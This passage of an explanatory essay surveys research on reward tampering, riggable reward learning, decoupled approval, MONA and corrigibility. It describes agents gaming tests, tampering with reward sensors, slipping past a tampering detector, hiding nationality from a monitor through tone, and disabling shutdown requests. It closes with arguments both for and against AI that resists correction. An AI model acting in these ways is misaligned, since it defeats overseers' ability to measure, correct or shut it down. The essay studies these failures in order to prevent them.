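| Setting | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress | Learning progress and the language model |
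|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The agent guided by the language model also learned more of the boring tasks, though it rarely practised them, presumably because practising the interesting ones had given it most of the skills it needed. But the Crafter test was fairly easy for the language model, because the researchers had made the boring tasks by repeating the interesting ones. In the kitchen, the language model invented the tasks, while the other two methods drew on random ones that were often too hard. Some of its advantage there probably came from choosing tasks of suitable difficulty.

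No rater scored the tasks during training, but the criterion came from human writing, so it was independent only at run time, not in origin. Zhang and colleagues also expect the criterion to fail when a system is optimized against it. If developers trained a system to invent tasks that the language model rated as interesting, the system might learn to exploit errors in those ratings. They propose correcting the model with regular human feedback, much as in RLHF, which would reintroduce human raters.

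A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a language model to write the code for new environments as well as to choose the tasks. The model can't read the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, so a second check compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones to judge whether it is still novel, surprising or worthwhile. This should catch more near-copies, but the judge is again a language model, and a learner could exploit its preferences.

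Giving a curious AI a human sense of what is interesting might stop it from preferring noise to people. It wouldn't answer Alexander's first objection, because scientists have that sense and still experiment on fruit flies.

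## Protecting the criterion from the learner instead of from the overseer

A curious learner with a human sense of what is interesting would still need someone to tell it which experiments not to run. If people do this, the learner may find ways to influence what they tell it. Several designs therefore leave the judgement with the overseers and try to stop the learner from influencing it. Similarly, Africa and Ting kept the grade a model gave itself out of its reward.

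### Choosing which parent to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that must learn what they should want while already acting. Their main example is a child who can ask only one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easy and worth 10 if banking is the goal, while becoming a doctor is harder and worth 1 if medicine is the goal.

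Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother, because that leads to the goal worth 10. It would ask her even if doing so lowered its reward by 1 whichever career was right, since 9 is still more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. The child's choice of parent determines its goal, and it learns nothing about which career is right.

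A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, what it will be taught. Let $h_m$ be the agent's history so far, $h_n$ a complete history, and $e(h_n)$ the average reward function that the process teaches after $h_n$. The condition is that

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\; e(h_n) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function $R$ depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter:

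$$P(R \mid h_n) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n)$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible world. The agent's actions affect the evidence it has about $\mu$, but not which reward function is right in each world. In the career example, everything depends on what the child believes about its parents:

| The child's belief before asking | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
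| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the second row, both parents offer the same odds of banking, so the child can't make banking more likely by choosing which one to ask. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's goal still depends on which one it asked.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that each one has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same reward function on average after every history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart can be strange. In the one they construct for the independent parents, if both parents would say "banker", the right goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent would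 recognise as their advice.

Another example shows why unriggability isn't enough. An agent's goal is to win a game of chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that will change its goal from winning to losing without affecting its colour. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent flips the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

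An agent can also gain by refusing to learn. In a small grid experiment, an agent could collect money, collect a stethoscope, or first walk to a parent and ask which career to pursue. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent never asked. Its goal therefore stayed half banker and half doctor, and it went straight for the money, expecting 4.9 points. Under the doctor goal it would have learned by asking, it earned −0.1.

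The proposed remedy is to base the goal on what people would have said if the agent had not interfered. If someone tells an agent to pursue whatever goal they put in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. If they tell it to pursue the goal they would have written if nobody had switched it on, writing the note no longer changes its goal. On the grid, an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have said collected the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

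The remedy has a serious drawback. If people see the agent doing harm and write a different note, the new note will have no effect, because the instruction excludes their reaction to the agent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging have to decide a great deal in advance.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

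In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is what the agent pursues. Everitt and Hutter, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as evidence about a hidden utility function $u$, much as a referee's verdict is evidence about the rules of a game. If the agent starts with a belief $C(u)$ and observes reward $r$ in state $s$, it updates by Bayes' rule:

$$C(u \mid s, r) \propto \begin{cases} C(u) & \text{if } u(s) = r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

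On its own, this doesn't prevent wireheading. Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. It can keep the game level, which is worth 0 under either goal, or lose and set its sensor to show +1. Only the second goal fits a reward of +1 after a loss, so the agent will become certain that losing was the aim, and it values the plan at 1. The altered sensor is a kind of delusion box that gives the agent false evidence about what it should want.

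Everitt and Hutter therefore add a constraint. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the agent's forecast of what its sensor will show, and $C(r \mid s)$ the forecast that follows from its beliefs about the goal. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that could result,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

After a loss, the agent's beliefs about the goal predict −1 with probability two-thirds and +1 with probability one-third. The altered sensor is certain to show +1, so the constraint forbids altering it. Losing with an unaltered sensor has an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, which is worse than a level game, so the agent keeps playing.

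The constraint also means that the agent can't expect its beliefs about the goal to move in any particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this with checking a fridge for milk, where deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any, though seeing milk should. Unriggability requires much the same thing of a learning process.

In a test of the idea on a toy model with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor showed the maximum reward. The constrained agent chose only among permitted states, and under most settings the sensor showed the true reward in all of these.

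The constraint doesn't exclude every fault. In the level game both goals predict a reward of 0, so the agent could leave its sensor stuck at 0, although it would gain nothing from this. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is honest, and how to ensure this is an open question. One suggestion is to fit the beliefs about the goal to a few situations where the designers know the sensor works, but the protection then depends on their being right about those situations.

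### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) offers a method that works with ordinary neural networks. The overseer gives each action an approval score that accounts for the action's long-term consequences. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest approval at each step and gets no credit for approval at later steps.

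Normally the overseer scores the action the agent has just taken. If that action tampers with the score, the update reinforces tampering. In decoupled approval, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks for a score on the other, $k$. It then applies the REINFORCE update only to $k$, using the score it receives as the reward, even if tampering has corrupted that score.

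As an invented example, suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves a score of 0. But tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action taken | Action scored | Score received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

In ordinary training only the first and last rows occur, so tampering scores 10 and working scores 1. With decoupling, all four rows are equally likely. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, which preserves the true difference of 1. Tampering still inflates the scores, but equally for both actions.

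The general proof is short. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest score and $c$ is the amount that tampering adds, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last expectation is zero, for the same reason that the baseline in REINFORCE doesn't bias the updates. We can separate $c$ from the gradient because $c$ depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The added amount makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction.

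The team tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The simulation stored each score as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could corrupt the score by pushing or carrying a block.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
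| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Most of the fall in tampering came when step-by-step approval replaced long-term rewards, before decoupling was added. Agents trained that way tampered when they passed a block on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

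The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people. The network is probably a more consistent overseer than any human. People would also find decoupled questions harder, because they would have to judge actions whose results they never see.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. An action might raise only its own score. If tampering in the example added 10 only to scores for tampering, working would average 1 and tampering 5, and training would favour tampering. Similarly, a chatbot that persuades its raters that flattery is kind could raise only the scores for flattery. The researchers suspect that decoupling would still help if the learner rarely chose such actions to begin with, but they haven't proved it.

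### Step-by-step approval for language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method on language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives early steps credit for rewards that arrive later, so a model can learn to prepare a hack in one step and carry it out in a later one. MONA gives each step credit only for its own score, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. It doesn't use a separately drawn action.

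In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, for instance because they all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

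In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decision.

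The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When the researchers based approval on the outcome after a frozen model finished the task, the learner began hinting at nationality to the frozen model and the hack returned. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible before seeing its results, which limits the learner to plans that the overseer can understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before it proved brilliant.

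MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as flattering a rater. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They didn't recommend the method for early-2025 systems, which they thought developers could still monitor and patch.

A real overseer's foresight would be imperfect, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced exact approval with a trained approximation. He tested it in a grid world where an agent can hack its reward by blocking a camera in order to score twice. With exact approval, the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best approximation, it never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in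 the original work, so the agent may have learned too little to either do the task or hack. The absence of hacking is therefore little evidence that the approximation is safe.

### The case for keeping correction possible

Overseers using decoupled approval or MONA can change their scores at any time. The agent gets no credit for later approval, so training gives it no incentive to steer those changes. This partly avoids the conflict that Armstrong and colleagues found between preventing rigging and allowing correction, but the agent gives up plans that its overseers can't understand.

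*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three reasons why people may need to change an agent's goal. They may have specified it badly, as OpenAI did when it rewarded users' approval. They may have specified it well, but the agent learned a different one. Or they may change their minds, perhaps because of something the agent has told them. If nobody can change the goal, any of these problems lasts as long as the agent does, so the designers would need to get the goal right before seeing how a capable agent pursues it.

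Leaving the goal open to change is hard because an agent usually achieves its current goal less well if someone replaces it. In Hudson's example, an agent walks to a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designers forbid the agent from refusing requests, it takes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it walks back and forth over the tile to trigger more requests.

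Hudson's solution first lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, which makes the button pointless. It then gives the agent a new short-sighted reward:

$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a \text{ with refusal}) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if the agent accepts requests} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses} \end{cases}$$

$Q$ is the total future reward that the agent expects under its original goal, and $\delta$ is a small bonus. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down, and the detour is worth 8. The agent gets 10 for taking the direct route and refusing, $10 + \delta$ for taking it and accepting, and at most $8 + \delta$ for the detour, so it goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

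This has a gap, because the reward doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests when doing so has no downside for it. Designers would have to make sure that disrupting the request channel always has at least a slight downside for the agent. Hudson also tried the idea on language models by changing their prompts, and the models disguised their reasoning from a monitor much less often. That is encouraging, but following a prompt is different from having learned a goal that allows changes.

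### The case against it

Hudson's agent accepts any change that comes through the designated channel, so whoever controls the channel controls the agent. People who misuse power usually need many others to cooperate, and some refuse. An AI that always accepts correction can be trained to stop refusing. If such systems did much of a country's work, a small group that captured the channel could do things that no human staff would have agreed to. Similarly, many constitutions make certain rights hard to repeal because a later government may be worse than the one that established them.

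Overseers acting in good faith can also do damage by correcting a model that is right. Doctors in 1980 would have corrected a model that blamed ulcers on bacteria, and a society that accepted slavery would have corrected a model that condemned it.

These are good reasons to fear overseers, but locking the criterion protects against only some of these dangers. The people who train the system choose what to lock in, so if they are malicious or mistaken, the lock makes their choice permanent. With its criterion locked, a model that believed the 1980 textbooks would have kept its error too. Locking helps only if the criterion is already better than what later overseers would change it to.

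A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the criterion has a serious fault, which honest overseers would repair, and a 5% chance that someone will later capture the channel and misuse it. Let $H_{\text{fault}}$ and $H_{\text{abuse}}$ be the harm in each case. Locking is then the better choice only if

$$0.05\,H_{\text{abuse}} > 0.20\,H_{\text{fault}}$$

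so the abuse would have to be more than four times as harmful as the fault. Someone who expects AI to make tyranny permanent could accept that ratio. Someone who thinks that a faulty criterion in a powerful AI could kill everyone would not. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but developers still discover serious faults in their training signals after release, which makes it hard to argue that the chance of a fault is small.

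An open channel also lets people reverse a mistaken correction, as long as they still control the channel. A captor could use it once and then close it, so it matters who can use it and for what. Developers could require several independent institutions to approve any change to the criterion, while letting any one of them halt the system. Developers could also train the system to refuse seriously harmful orders without resisting shutdown or retraining. A determined captor could still retrain it, but only with the other institutions' agreement.
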